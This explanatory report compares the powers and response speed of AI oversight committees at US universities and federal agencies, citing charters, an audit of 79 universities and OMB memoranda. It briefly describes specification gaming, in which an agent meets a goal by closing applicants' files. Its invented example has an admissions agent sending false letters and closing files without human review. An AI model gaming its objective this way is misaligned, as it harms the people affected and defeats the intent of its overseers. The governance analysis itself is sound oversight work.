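# Human oversight committees for AI systems in universities and public institutions: their powers and their response speed

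## What is an AI oversight committee, and what powers can it have?

An AI oversight committee is a standing group that advises on, reviews or makes decisions about an institution's AI systems. The details of its role matter. Suppose a university admissions office uses an AI system to chase incomplete applications. The system identifies missing documents, writes to applicants and updates their records, and nobody checks the letters before they go out. At nine on a Friday night, it starts telling applicants whose documents have arrived that the university has closed their files. The office is empty until Monday, and the AI committee, which approved the system in the spring, does not meet for another three weeks.

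Even if the members could meet that night, they might have no power to stop the letters. Some committees can only make recommendations. Others decide whether a system may start but have no stated role afterwards.

### The agent and its owner

The admissions system is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting without human approval of each step. Tools here are other software the system can operate, such as a mail server or a database. Published definitions differ in some details. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, also requires a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) to control the agent, and memory that lasts between interactions. An OECD expert group, whose work appears in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex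 objectives over long periods.

For an oversight committee, the most important part of the definition is that the system acts without a person's approval. Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) describes workflows in which agents' actions are either complete or waiting in a queue for a person to approve. If the admissions system queued every letter for a clerk to approve, it would fall outside the definition used here, and Friday's mistaken letters would still be unsent on Monday morning.

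A chatbot that only answers questions could give an applicant the same false news, but she would have to ask first, and the chatbot would not change her record. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, Perez (2026) attributes this difference to an agent's direct access to tools, which lets it take actions that a chatbot can only describe. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this matters for oversight because many rules assume that a human user stands between an AI system and its effects on the world, and with an agent that person may be absent.

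Agents can also find a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, warns of this as "specification gaming" (ASD, 2026). For example, if the admissions office had set the goal as "reduce the number of incomplete files", an agent could achieve it by closing the files.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's tools, which determine what it can do, from its configuration, which determines how much it does alone. A committee that approves products by name can therefore miss changes in how they are configured. For example, a university may approve a writing assistant in March, and a staff member may switch on automatic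 sending in September. The product is the same, but the committee has not reviewed it with that setting on.

The system owner is the person or unit in the institution accountable for an AI system. In the example, this is the director of admissions, who knows the agent's purpose and who depends on it. The owner may not have the practical means to stop the system, since the mail server may belong to the IT department, and may also lack the authority. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to handling security incidents, lists system owners among the people who can advise on priorities and who need regular updates. In the guide, decisions on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service may fall to the leadership team.

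### Incident and containment

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorisation. Security teams generally use a narrower definition. The one that Nelson and colleagues adopt covers threats, without lawful authority, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, together with breaches of law or of security and acceptable use policies. The admissions case fits this definition badly because there is no intruder, the agent is using permissions that the university gave it, and the mail system is working as it should. The false entries arguably damage the integrity of the records, and a good security team might well take the case on. But a team whose alarms are set up to detect stolen passwords could miss the letters going out all weekend.

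Containment is the first action that stops an incident from continuing, such as revoking the agent's access to the mail server or taking the whole service offline. It does not repair the damage, so somebody will still have to write to the applicants about the letters already sent, correct the records and find the fault. Nelson and colleagues likewise separate containment from eradication, which removes the causes and entry points, and from recovery, which restores normal operation. The distinction is useful for committees because much of the repair can wait for a meeting.

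### Four kinds of body

An advisory committee makes recommendations, and someone else decides. Under the structure Virginia Tech has set out, for example, its AI Working Committee makes recommendations to campus leadership, while the leaders and units that run the systems make deployment decisions. The committee's role is also advisory for high-risk systems, on which it advises the executive.

A review or approval board assesses particular systems or uses. Kennesaw State University's *AI Governance Committee*, for example, reviews proposed uses of AI tools and publishes an inventory of approved tools and acceptable uses. A tool approved as a writing assistant may later become an agent, and listing acceptable uses as well as tools helps with this problem if someone compares the list with what staff actually do.

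An executive governance board consists of senior officers, or reports directly to them, and makes decisions that affect the whole institution. The University of Alabama's *Governance Groups* include one, with members from academic affairs, finance, IT, research and the legal office. It has the final say on generative AI tools proposed for university-wide use, and it handles cases referred by the four working groups below it. These groups cover administration, research, instruction and student use, and each is an approval board within its own domain.

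A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people. Whether it reviews an AI system depends on how the system is used. It would probably never review the admissions agent as ordinary office software, but it would if a psychologist at the same university were using the agent to study how applicants react to rejection.

A committee's name does not reliably show which kind it is. UW–Madison's *AI for Enterprise Steering Committee (AISC)* (2025) charters a body to provide strategic leadership on AI adoption, investment and governance across the administrative units of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. CU Boulder's *AI Strategic Steering Committee*, at the University of Colorado, has almost the same name, but it is charged with advising and is explicitly not meant to override existing campus units. Institutions also place one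 kind of body above another. Under UAB's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2023), at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the advisory committee leads the work on AI risk and recommends policies, and a President's Risk Cabinet above it provides executive oversight.

### The scale of powers

Powers are a better basis than names for comparing oversight bodies. The scale below has six steps, each applied to the invented case.

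| Power | What the body may do | In the admissions case |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend a course of action to whoever decides | Urge the director of admissions to switch the agent off |
| Review | Examine a system and report on it | Ask for the agent's logs and set out what went wrong |
| Approve | Decide whether a system may go into use | Allow or refuse the launch in the spring |
| Attach conditions | Allow use only within stated limits | Require a clerk's signature on any letter that closes a file |
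| Suspend | Order a running system to stop for a time | Cut off the agent's mail access until someone finds the fault |
| End | Order a running system out of use for good | Retire the agent and give the work back to clerks |

These steps fall into three broader kinds of power. A committee with advisory power can make recommendations, but someone else decides. Reviews that end in a report also count as advisory. A committee with approval power decides whether a system may go into use and on what conditions. A committee with suspension power can order a system already in use to stop, temporarily or permanently.

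The powers are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a body that holds one may not hold those before it. For example, a head of IT security may be able to disconnect any system on the network but have no vote on which systems the university adopts, while an approval board may have that vote but be unable to disconnect a system.

Conditions are a stronger power than their place in the middle of the scale suggests. Alabama's working groups may limit a tool to specific uses or bar it from sensitive data, which reduces the harm an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. A condition could also require the system owner to halt the agent after a certain number of complaints. This would let a committee without suspension power arrange for a stop, but only if somebody counts the complaints.

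A committee can reasonably suspend an AI system on a strong suspicion, because a suspension is reversible, but it should hold a proper inquiry before ending the system for good. Nelson and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest planning how long a containment measure will last, from an emergency workaround of a few hours to a permanent solution. A charter that grants a power to suspend should also name who may lift the suspension, or the suspension may become permanent in practice.

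### A power over the launch is not a power over the running system

A committee that can refuse a system does not necessarily have the power to stop one that is already running. A body that gives permission would seem able to withdraw it, but an implied power is a weak basis for action when a technician has to decide, at nine o'clock on a Friday night, whether to disconnect a service on the word of one committee member. The technician will want to know whether one member can speak for the committee, and an approval procedure has no reason to cover that question.

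Under Alabama's published rules, the executive group may "approve, deny, or require modification" of tools, and the working groups may prohibit tools that present unacceptable risk. A prohibition or required modification could in principle apply to a tool that staff already use, but neither power comes with an explicit provision for suspending one.

Delay also has opposite effects before and after a launch. If a committee cannot find a quorum to approve an agent, the agent stays out of use, which is cautious but causes some frustration in the admissions office. If the committee cannot find a quorum to suspend an agent that is already running, the agent continues whatever it was doing, such as sending letters.

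An approval rests on a description of the system and perhaps a trial, and this evidence also changes. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise regulation that assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. They consider this assumption brittle for agents that act and adapt on their own. They are writing about legislation, but a university committee makes the same assumption if it approves an agent and does not review it again.

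Perez breaks the problem of stopping into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. About 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained showed no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element in informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. Some practical capacity to intervene existed, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity that was missing.

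The admissions agent belongs on both sides of that split, because it is an agent and the harm it causes is false information. Published accounts of incidents may also contain little information about who held which authority inside an organisation. The split is therefore a rough indication, but it is still a reason to doubt that better charters would be enough.

Official guidance has begun to ask for technical ways to stop AI agents. The DTA (2026) announced guidance in June that covers mechanisms to intervene in agents or shut them down safely, and ASD (2026) called in July for means to interrupt or halt them. A mechanism of this kind, often called a kill switch, still needs someone with permission to use it. That person may hold delegated authority, which is a power that a committee or executive has given in advance to a named person, for use without a meeting.

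### The four parts of response time

Response time runs from the start of an incident to containment, and it has four parts.

- Detection lasts from the first wrong letter until a person or a monitoring program notices that something is wrong.
- Notification is the time the news takes to reach someone with the power to stop the agent.
- Decision is the time that person or body takes to settle on a stop.
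- Action is the time between the order and the moment the agent actually stops sending letters.

Other writers use some of these words differently. Nelson and colleagues use "incident notification" to mean formally informing customers, regulators and others affected, which may happen long after containment. *AIR* (2026) describes a research system that handles incidents while an agent is running. Its "response time" covers only the time taken to carry out containment and recovery steps, which is closer to what "action" means here. AIR's software decides whether an incident has occurred, so its figures exclude the hours in which a complaint sits unread or a manager cannot be reached. A response time in seconds for such a system may therefore not be comparable with one in days for a university, even if both are accurate.

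It can be hard to tell where detection ends and decision begins. Nelson and colleagues point out that it often takes further analysis to establish that an adverse event is an incident. If an applicant complains about an odd letter on Saturday and the help desk reads the message on Monday, detection within the university ends on Monday. The director may then spend another day finding out whether the fault affects one applicant or hundreds, and that day counts as part of the decision.

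The committee's meeting schedule affects the speed of a response only when the committee alone may make the decision. The committee influences the other parts of the response beforehand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes oversight as monitoring a system in operation, detecting failures and intervening, and gives committees the role of allocating those responsibilities. In the spring, the admissions committee could have decided who would read the agent's outgoing mail at weekends, who that person should call, and who would hold the password to the mail server.

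## How do universities set up these committees, and what may they decide?

A university sets up an AI committee through a charter or charge, a document that defines the committee's tasks and membership. Some charters are a single page, while others are followed by a policy, a procedure and a guidance document. Most of their text covers systems that are not yet in use. Much less of it covers systems already running, such as an agent that sends letters, and the power to stop such an agent may be in a separate set of rules.

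### Who creates the committee and who sits on it

Tricia Serio, the provost (chief academic officer) of the University of Washington, created the university's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee* in a letter dated 7 May 2026. The committee has 23 members, including two chairs. About half are professors, in fields including computer science, law, philosophy and linguistics. Others work in areas such as the libraries, IT infrastructure and staff benefits, and two come from student organisations.

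Elsewhere, the IT department takes the initiative. Under Appalachian State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance*, the chief information officer (CIO), who heads that department, establishes a committee of 10 to 12 people. Of the twelve members listed for 2023–24, three are from IT services, four are from academic departments and none are students. Where the document sets the committee's size, it uses the name "HIPAA-OC". HIPAA is the US health privacy law, so the charge was probably adapted from another committee's.

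Virginia Tech's provost and chief operating officer charged a working group with drafting a framework for responsible AI use (Virginia Tech, 2025), and the group's report proposed a governance structure. The resulting AI Working Committee belongs to a system of IT committees that the university began in 2022 and revised in 2025. Under Virginia Tech's *Information Technology Governance*, the provost and chief operating officer co-chair an executive committee that appoints the working committees' members and one of each committee's two co-chairs. The members choose the other co-chair. Virginia Tech still described the AI structure as "recommended" in April 2026, although the AI committee already appears in the university's chart of standing committees.

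The University of Texas at Austin has a 15-member advisory committee of faculty, administrators and only one student, a first-year chemical engineer, according to the university's *UT Forms AI Advisory Committee to Shape a Responsible Future*. The coordinator, Mario Guerra, is the administrator responsible for AI platforms, and one of the committee's first tasks is to help decide whether the university should keep its main platform, UT Spark. Members therefore have direct access to someone who can change the platform, but he is also organising the review of a product he is responsible for.

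Kennesaw State University's *KSU Institutional Artificial Intelligence Guidance Document* (2026) assigns committee seats by office. Academic Affairs chairs the committee, which represents thirteen units, including legal affairs, internal audit, cybersecurity and research. The university's published member list names ten people. One is the chief information security officer (CISO), who probably has the technical means to cut off a system, regardless of what the committee as a whole is allowed to do.

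### Advice, approval and the last word

Virginia Tech's AI committee reports to an IT advisory committee, which sits below the executive committee. The university sorts IT projects by risk and reach. Narrow, lower-risk projects go to the relevant working committee, moderate ones need sponsorship from the advisory committee, and the riskiest and broadest need it from the executive committee. This sorting is sensible, but it sends the most serious cases to the body that meets least often. Under the university's rules, working committees meet monthly, the advisory committee every other month and the executive committee three times a year. A working committee cancels its meeting if it has nothing on the agenda a week beforehand.

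UT Austin also has three tiers. A technical working group assesses whether proposals are feasible and secure, an advisory group recommends policies and priorities, and the Enterprise Technology Executive Committee is the "final arbiter of all AI governance decisions". Unresolved issues move up to the next tier. But the university's colleges, schools and units manage their own projects and deployment decisions. A college could apparently decide by itself to deploy an admissions agent, within the university's policies, and the executive committee might hear of it only if someone escalated a dispute.

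The university says in one place that the middle tier meets every other month and in another that it meets quarterly. The web page is labeled "AI-assisted draft", so such details may not be final.

At Kennesaw State University, the committee's power depends on the document. The AI policy that Kennesaw State University (2026) adopted in May requires the committee to review and approve uses of AI tools before anyone buys or deploys them, which is approval power. But Kennesaw State University's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), in force since 11 August, leaves the final decision to the provost:

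1. A member of staff submits a proposal, and an intake reviewer checks that it is complete.
2. The committee assesses autonomy, cost and risk, and sends back its guidance.
3. The proposer confirms that they have dealt with every point the committee raised.
4. The provost, or another designated executive, approves the proposal, approves it with conditions, or rejects or returns it.

Under this procedure the committee's role is close to advisory. If a provost approved an agent over the committee's objections, the agent could run under the procedure but not under a literal reading of the policy. This conflict may never arise in practice, because a provost has good reason to follow a critical assessment from the university's own security and legal staff.

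The committee's assessment includes a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. Level 0 is software that follows fixed rules, and level 4 covers multiple agents with physical reach. The admissions agent from the previous section would belong at level 2 (autonomous action in a single domain) or, because its letters go to people outside the university, at level 3 (which includes external action). The procedure attaches no fixed conditions to any level, so any extra safeguard for an agent depends on what the committee recommends and the provost requires.

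Appalachian State University's committee must review new proposals and evaluate their risks, but its charge does not specify who decides after the review. Its main deliverable is a set of AI principles. The University of Washington's committee is designing oversight for the university, and its charge gives it no systems to approve in the meantime. Serio asked it for a working definition of AI, recommendations for a university-wide framework, policy language and a proposed governance structure, which might be a standing committee or an office.

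Advisory committees are common at other universities too. San José State University's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* advises the president and cabinet, and in 2026–27 it will do this partly by reviewing a portfolio of university projects. The University of Virginia's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning* advises the provost. Loyola University New Orleans' *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2025) is an "advisory and strategic body". The Provost Council approved its charter three days after the Faculty Senate reviewed it. In Texas, UNT System's *AI Governance and Review* is more operational and gives requests a light or a comprehensive review. Some requests result only in guidance, and others go to a committee or to an enterprise governance review.

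### What the charters provide for systems already in use

Kennesaw State University has the most detailed rules on reassessing AI tools. The committee reviews every tool in its inventory once a year. A substantive change, such as a major update to the underlying model or a new owner for the vendor, may trigger a reassessment within 90 days, or at contract renewal for contracted services. The unit that sponsors the tool must promptly tell the committee about any such change. The procedure also requires periodic audits, and a new submission when a tool's model, functionality or type of data changes significantly.

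These rules would help with the writing assistant that a staff member later set to send messages automatically, because the new setting changes what the tool does and so should send it back to the committee. But the committee depends on someone reporting the change, and the audits have no stated frequency. The guidance refers to changes that could affect a tool's approval status, which implies that the university can withdraw an approval. However, the August procedure has no emergency step and no provision for switching a tool off during reassessment.

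The other universities' documents have less on the subject. UT Austin's advisory group supports bias audits and monitoring, and takes unresolved AI issues from across the campus. Appalachian State University's committee reviews "feature upgrades" as well as new proposals, so it can review a tool already in use when the vendor adds an agent. Serio asked the University of Washington's committee to include policies to ensure human oversight and a process for periodic review. Neither these provisions nor Virginia Tech's published structure includes a power to suspend or covers emergencies.

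| University | Set up or appointed by | Members | Meetings | Role | Systems already in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech | Executive committee appoints | Number set in committee's charter | Monthly | Advises | Advice on high-risk uses |
| UT Austin (advisory group) | Not stated | 15, one a student | Every other month | Advises; executive committee decides | Bias audits and monitoring |
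| Appalachian State University | CIO | 10–12 | Not stated | Reviews; decision-maker not stated | Review of feature upgrades |
| Kennesaw State University | Not stated; Academic Affairs chairs | 13 units | Monthly, August to May | Assesses; provost decides | Annual review, audits, resubmission after changes |
| University of Washington | Provost | 23, two from student bodies | Not stated | Advises provost | To propose periodic review |

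### Powers outside the charter

The University System of Georgia, to which Kennesaw belongs, may order the university to suspend an AI tool, although Kennesaw's own procedure does not provide for this. The system's rules apply alongside the university's own. *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (Watson, 2024), a companion to the system's IT handbook, gives this power to the system's CIO or CISO. The institution must then stop operating the tool, investigate and, if warranted, carry out a plan to reduce the risk before starting it again. Under the system's *Board of Regents Policy Manual*, institutions' policies or procedures should align with this guide.

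Watson also makes each institution responsible for identifying a person with enough continuing authority over each AI tool to "authorize and deauthorize operation". In the admissions case, this could be the director of admissions. The provision means that the system owner, who is accountable for the system, also has the authority to stop it. However, a guide cannot ensure that this person has the technical access to do so, such as the password to the mail server.

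Georgia Tech, another member of the system, has included the suspension power in its own draft policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Administrative and Employment Contexts Policy* (2026), which dates from July and has no effective date yet. Under the draft, an AI Governance Committee approves tools for use across the university, and local contacts approve tools for limited use within a unit. The CIO or CISO of either Georgia Tech or the university system can order an emergency suspension, and staff must then stop using the tool immediately. Units that rely on AI for critical functions must also keep a plan for doing the work another way, which removes one common reason to hesitate before suspending a tool.

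Georgia Tech's draft requires a risk assessment before anyone develops or deploys "intelligent automations", which include agentic AI, and it requires continuous monitoring of them. Depending on the risk, it may also require committee oversight and a documented decision on whether to go ahead. A committee can take its time deciding whether to adopt an agent, because an officer can suspend the agent without waiting for the committee to meet again.

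Two details of the wording could still cause delay, because a cautious officer might wait too long for more evidence. First, the officers may act when a tool is "confirmed" to have harmful consequences, and the system guide similarly requires "an appropriate investigation" first. If an applicant complains about one strange letter on a Friday night, no harm has been confirmed yet. Second, the draft is inconsistent about the threshold. The suspension clause covers operational, reputational, privacy, security or malicious consequences of any size, while the list of the officers' responsibilities refers only to "severe" ones.

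Other universities may have similar powers in their general IT security rules, which would not mention AI committees. If a committee's charter doesn't include a power to suspend AI systems, the committee probably lacks that power, but someone else at the university may still have it. Committee members need to know which officer to call, and the charter may not name that officer.

### What an audit of 79 universities measured

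In *The Due Process Deficit*, Teleki, Choi and colleagues give a broader picture than a handful of charters can. They audited the public AI governance material of 79 US universities, including public and private research universities and teaching colleges. They chose the institutions for variety, aiming for about four of each type in each region of the country. They found candidates with ChatGPT's help and checked them against the standard US classification of universities. Because the sample is not random, its averages do not describe American universities as a whole.

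The researchers collected official web pages and documents for each university in December 2025. Three paid annotators then judged, for each university, whether those materials supported eleven statements, spending at most five minutes on each. The statements fall into four groups:

- policy clarity, such as whether the university defines AI use (two statements);
- support for faculty, such as training and sample syllabus language (four);
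- feedback, including whether faculty and student committees on AI policy exist (three);
- tools that claim to detect AI-written work, including whether a finding of misconduct requires human review (two).

An annotator's rating counts as 1 if the material is clearly present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is absent, contradictory or too hard to find in the time. The resulting Academic AI Capacity Index averages the ratings within each group and then combines the groups by weight. In the main version, each group's weight equals its number of statements, so the formula reduces to

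score = 100 × (total of the ratings) ÷ 33,

since eleven statements and three annotators make 33 ratings. The University of New Hampshire came first with 81.82, equivalent to 27 points out of 33. Creighton University and the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth came last with 27.27, or 9 points. The middle score was 60.61.

Across types, sizes and regions, universities scored better on policy clarity and faculty support than on feedback and detection tools. Teleki and colleagues conclude that universities have written rules faster than they have set up procedures for questioning decisions made under them. They report that most of the universities publish no guidance on how staff reach a misconduct finding based on a detection tool, whether a person must review it, or what recourse the student has. A student whose own work is wrongly flagged can probably find her university's definition of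 AI-generated content, but she may not be able to find out who can overturn the result.

That finding on redress is plausible, but the index supports only part of it. One of the eleven statements covers human review of misconduct findings, but none covers whether an affected person can appeal, so a university could have an excellent appeals process and score no higher for it. No statement covers stopping a system either, so a university earns the same credit for a faculty committee that can halt an agent as for one that can only advise. UT Austin ranked fourth of the 79, with a score of 77.27, although its published structure gives the advisory committee no power to suspend anything. The University of Washington's score of 57.58 predates Serio's letter, so it does not reflect the new committee.

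The index measures what an outsider can find and understand in a few minutes. Teleki and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that students without inside contacts depend on published rules. They acknowledge that the score excludes material behind a university login and does not assess internal decision-making, and they treat it as a lower bound. A committee could score well without ever meeting, or score badly despite intervening every week because its procedures are on an intranet.

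Individual scores also need some caution. The annotators agreed only modestly on particular statements, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers treat this disagreement as a sign that the material is unclear, which is reasonable up to a point, but hurried readers also disagree about clear documents. Changing the weights left the overall ranking much the same but moved at least one university by 46 places. The broad gap between rules and procedures is better supported than any university's exact position. The sample and the charters above are all American, so neither is much of a guide to universities in other countries.

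### Should the committees stay advisory?

Much of the case for advisory committees comes from shared governance, the tradition in which faculty and administrators run a university together. Teleki and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which drew on about 500 responses from its members. Some 71 per cent were concerned that administrators were making decisions about AI without meaningful input from faculty and students. The AAUP represents professors and favours shared governance, so its members may be more worried than most. It proposed that committees of faculty, staff and students, elected by their own constituencies, monitor and review the university's AI purchases and policies.

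An advisory committee can provide that voice while leaving decisions with officers who answer for the budget and the results. It also brings in knowledge that an IT department lacks. Guerra made this argument for UT Austin's committee, saying that the technology affects every part of the university and that its governance needs input from every field. A professor of nursing may see at once why an AI system should not rank clinical placements, even if she cannot administer a server, but putting her on call for outages would be a poor use of her time.

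Academic freedom is another reason to limit these committees' powers. A committee that can ban tools could end a colleague's course or experiment because a majority disliked the method. The draft at Georgia Tech leaves decisions that affect only teaching and research with the senior officers for those areas and their designees. This limits the reach of the central AI programme, though it still puts administrators in charge. Research on people has separate safeguards, and under Kennesaw State University's guidance, AI review does not replace review by the ethics board. The University of Virginia asks its committee to approach AI as a reason to think about educational goals, and the power to suspend tools would add little to that work.

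One objection to advisory committees is that they cannot stop anything themselves. Even if Virginia Tech's committee agreed unanimously that an agent was dangerous, a campus leader would still have to act. The published structures at Virginia Tech, UT Austin and the University of Washington also set no deadline for the decision-maker to answer a recommendation. Members may spend many hours on a committee and never learn whether anyone followed their advice.

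The shared-governance argument is also weaker in practice than in principle. The AAUP wanted elected members, but at Virginia Tech the executive committee appoints the working committee that will advise it. The university's five senates, which represent faculty, staff and students, do however each choose a member of the advisory committee one level up. UT Austin's committee has only one student member, and Kennesaw's list of units includes no student seat. Administrators have less reason to expect frank advice from advisers they chose themselves, though they may still receive it.

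The arguments for an advisory role apply best to choices that improve with discussion, such as which tools to adopt, on what terms and for which courses. They have little relevance to stopping the admissions agent at nine on a Friday night. A committee of 23 people would be badly suited to that even with full suspension power, because someone would first have to reach most of the members. The objection is most serious at a university where no other person has the power to stop a system, or where nobody knows who does. The Georgia rules give this power to named officers, so the committee can remain a place for deliberation. The University of Washington's committee could propose something similar, because its final report must include a governance structure and its charge doesn't prevent it from including a suspension power.

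## Can a government agency's AI board take a system out of use?

US federal agencies must stop using certain AI systems that lack the required safeguards, a duty that most of the university charters don't impose. But the duty falls on "the agency" as a whole, which may employ tens of thousands of people. Its AI governance board has no express power to order a stop. Its chief AI officer has a better claim to that power, but the officer's clearest powers would stop a system only indirectly.

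The duty comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought signed it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. The memorandum applies to every executive agency, but it excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not follow its main rules on risk. Much of the text encourages agencies to adopt AI faster, and the rules on stopping its use take up only a few lines.

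### The officer, the board and the official who accepts the risk

Each agency head had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. This officer advises the agency head, keeps an inventory of the agency's AI uses, sets up processes for monitoring the most consequential ones and oversees compliance with the risk rules. The officer must also promote the adoption of AI, which gives the person best placed to argue for stopping a system some reason to keep it running.

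The larger agencies, those listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or someone of equivalent rank chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Other members come from offices such as IT, cybersecurity, budget, privacy, civil rights and legal counsel. The board's task is to "coordinate and govern" issues related to the agency's use of AI.

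An agency could read "govern" broadly enough to include a power of suspension. However, the memorandum contains no quorum, voting rule, meeting schedule or emergency procedure for the board, which would be strange if OMB had expected boards to switch off running systems.

The official who accepts a system's risks matters as much as these two. Agencies must allow trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept the risks of an AI use, and Vought encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the results of the programme concerned. That person will often be the system owner. The official signs the system's impact assessment, so refusing to sign should keep the system out of use. The official can presumably also stop accepting a risk later, but the memorandum has no procedure for withdrawing a signature.

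### Which systems an agency must stop

The duty to stop applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Vought lists categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, police risk assessments of individuals, and decisions on whether someone may keep receiving a benefit. A system can be high-impact even if a person reviews its output.

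Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for such systems:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review;
- monitor the system in use, with periodic human review;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
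- give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use does not comply with these practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This duty is easier to carry out because it applies only to the AI, not the whole service. For example, a benefits website can stay open while staff turn off the AI that sorts its claims.

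### Who would give the order

Suppose a federal benefits office runs an agent much like the one in the university admissions office. The agent checks claimants' documents, writes to claimants, and closes the files of those who have sent nothing, which ends their payments. One Friday it starts closing the files of people whose documents have arrived. Under the memorandum, stopping the agent would go roughly as follows.

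1. Staff learn of the fault, through monitoring or from a claimant who asks for a human review.
2. They establish that the use is high-impact. Here that is easy, because the agent determines whether people continue to receive a benefit.
3. They find that the agency has failed to follow one or more of the minimum practices.
4. They check whether a waiver or an exemption for pilot programmes excuses the failure.
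5. Someone acting for the agency orders the stop, and technical staff turn the agent off.

The agent's mistakes do not in themselves prove non-compliance, because it could be closing the wrong files even if the office had tested it, trained its staff, monitored the results and offered appeals. Vought gives officials a less clear reason to stop the agent in this case than when a safeguard is missing. The agency must have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level, and must stop using it if proper risk mitigation is impossible. The monitoring practice also requires "appropriate mitigations". An official could rely on any of these provisions to switch the agent off that evening, but could also decide to try a software fix first.

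The memorandum also leaves open who gives the order. The agency head could certainly give it, or delegate the authority to someone else. The chief AI officer (CAIO) arguably could too, because the introduction to the risk rules makes "agencies and their CAIOs" responsible for the items that follow, the first of which includes terminating non-compliant AI. The officer must also have the authority needed to oversee compliance.

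That reading is plausible, but the sentence that requires a stop refers only to the agency. By contrast, where OMB wanted the chief AI officer to decide personally, as with waivers, the memorandum names the officer and forbids delegation. If the officer ordered the benefits office to switch off its agent, the office's director might therefore object that overseeing compliance is different from commanding another unit. The agency head can prevent that argument by delegating authority to the officer in advance.

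The case that the board can take a system out of use is weaker. Its chair could probably order a stop without calling a meeting, but would be acting as the agency's second-in-command rather than as chair. An agency could also adopt an internal policy that lets its board suspend systems, since nothing in the memorandum forbids it. But a board with members from eight or more offices would respond slowly if an AI agent were closing files on a Friday evening.

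Some officials have older powers that do not depend on the AI rules. A long-standing OMB circular requires federal information systems to have an authorization to operate, and Vought leaves that process and officials' existing authorities in place. An official who can withdraw such an authorization may be able to take the whole system offline, regardless of the AI board's view. General IT security rules may give university officers a similar power.

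The memorandum sets no deadline in hours or days for a stop. The word "safely" may justify some delay, because switching off a system abruptly could leave claimants unpaid. The fail-safe may be the fastest protection. The benefits office could, for example, set its agent to halt after closing an unusual number of files in an hour, so that nobody would have to decide who can act for the agency before the harm stopped. But agencies need a fail-safe only "when practicable" and consistent with their existing practices, so some systems may run without one.

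### Waivers as a way to continue, and to stop

Only an agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other officials, may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in context and find in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it remains valid, and reassess it after significant changes.

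There are good reasons for such a rule. If an AI system warns of faults in a dam, for example, turning it off because staff have missed a training session could be more dangerous than leaving it on. But the second ground for a waiver is broad, and it becomes easier to meet as an agency comes to depend more on a system. If the benefits office has moved its clerks to other work, it can truthfully report that stopping the agent would disrupt a critical operation.

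The chief AI officer can also revoke a waiver at any time, and the agency must then discontinue the system if it doesn't meet the practice that was waived. Similarly, the officer can at any time overrule a programme official's decision that a system is not high-impact, which brings the system under the minimum practices. Neither power can stop a system that already complies with every practice, and both leave someone else to turn the system off.

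Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. The memorandum doesn't define a limited duration, so an end date in the certificate would help prevent a pilot from becoming permanent.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

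M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which OMB issued in March 2024 under President Biden. M-24-10 set up much the same structure of officers, boards, minimum practices and waivers. The two memos' rules on stopping a system differ mostly in detail.

| Matter | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
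| AI covered | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI | One category, high-impact AI |
| Deadline | Comply by 1 December 2024 or stop, with extensions of up to a year | Document the practices within 365 days; discontinue non-compliant uses |
| Risk found to be unacceptable in use | Stop as soon as practicable if mitigation is insufficient | Cease use if proper mitigation is not possible |
| Chief AI officer's role | Help set controls so that the agency does not use non-compliant AI | Oversee compliance |
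| Exempting a use presumed to be covered | Chief AI officer only | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer |
| Board meetings | At least twice a year | No frequency set |
| Human review of running systems | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic |

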